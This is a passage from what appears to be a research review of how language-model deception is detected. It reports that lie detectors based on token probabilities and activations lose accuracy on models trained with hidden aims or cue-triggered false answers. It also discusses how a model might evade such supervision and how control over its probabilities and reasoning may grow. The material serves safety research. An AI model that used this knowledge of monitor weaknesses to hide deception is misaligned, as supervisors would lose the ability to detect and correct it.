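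On prompted lies by the original models, the detectors based on probabilities or activations had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained versions, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, and the detector based on token probabilities was close to chance. The model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected versions whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

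Nobody trained these versions to defeat the detectors, yet their probabilities stopped revealing lies. Results from prompted models are therefore a poor guide to models that acquired a hidden aim in training, and such a model may not need to fake its probabilities to avoid detection.

Asad and colleagues found something similar with models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared in the prompt. In five of the six models they analysed, the false answers had lower average token probabilities than the true ones, so the distortion was still visible. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the averages were 0.896 for false answers and 0.890 for true ones. The model also rated its false answers as very likely to be correct, behaving as if it believed them. A supervisor would see a wrong answer displayed with honest-looking probabilities,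 and this could happen without any intention to deceive.

Token probabilities are a weak sign of deception even in models without such training. When Qwen3-32B deceived under pressure from the scenario, low average token probability identified the deceptive answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, compared with nearly 0.9 for low stated belief. For GPT-OSS-20B, token probability did better than stated belief on one benchmark, but that result is based on only about 30 deceptive answers. A model therefore gains little by manipulating its token probabilities, because supervisors have little reason to trust them.

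Most logit-level tests used small or older models, which is a more serious gap. Control over written reasoning rose sharply between two successive OpenAI flagship models, so control over probabilities may have improved too. Outside researchers usually can't check this without access to the logprobs, and the developers have not published such a test.
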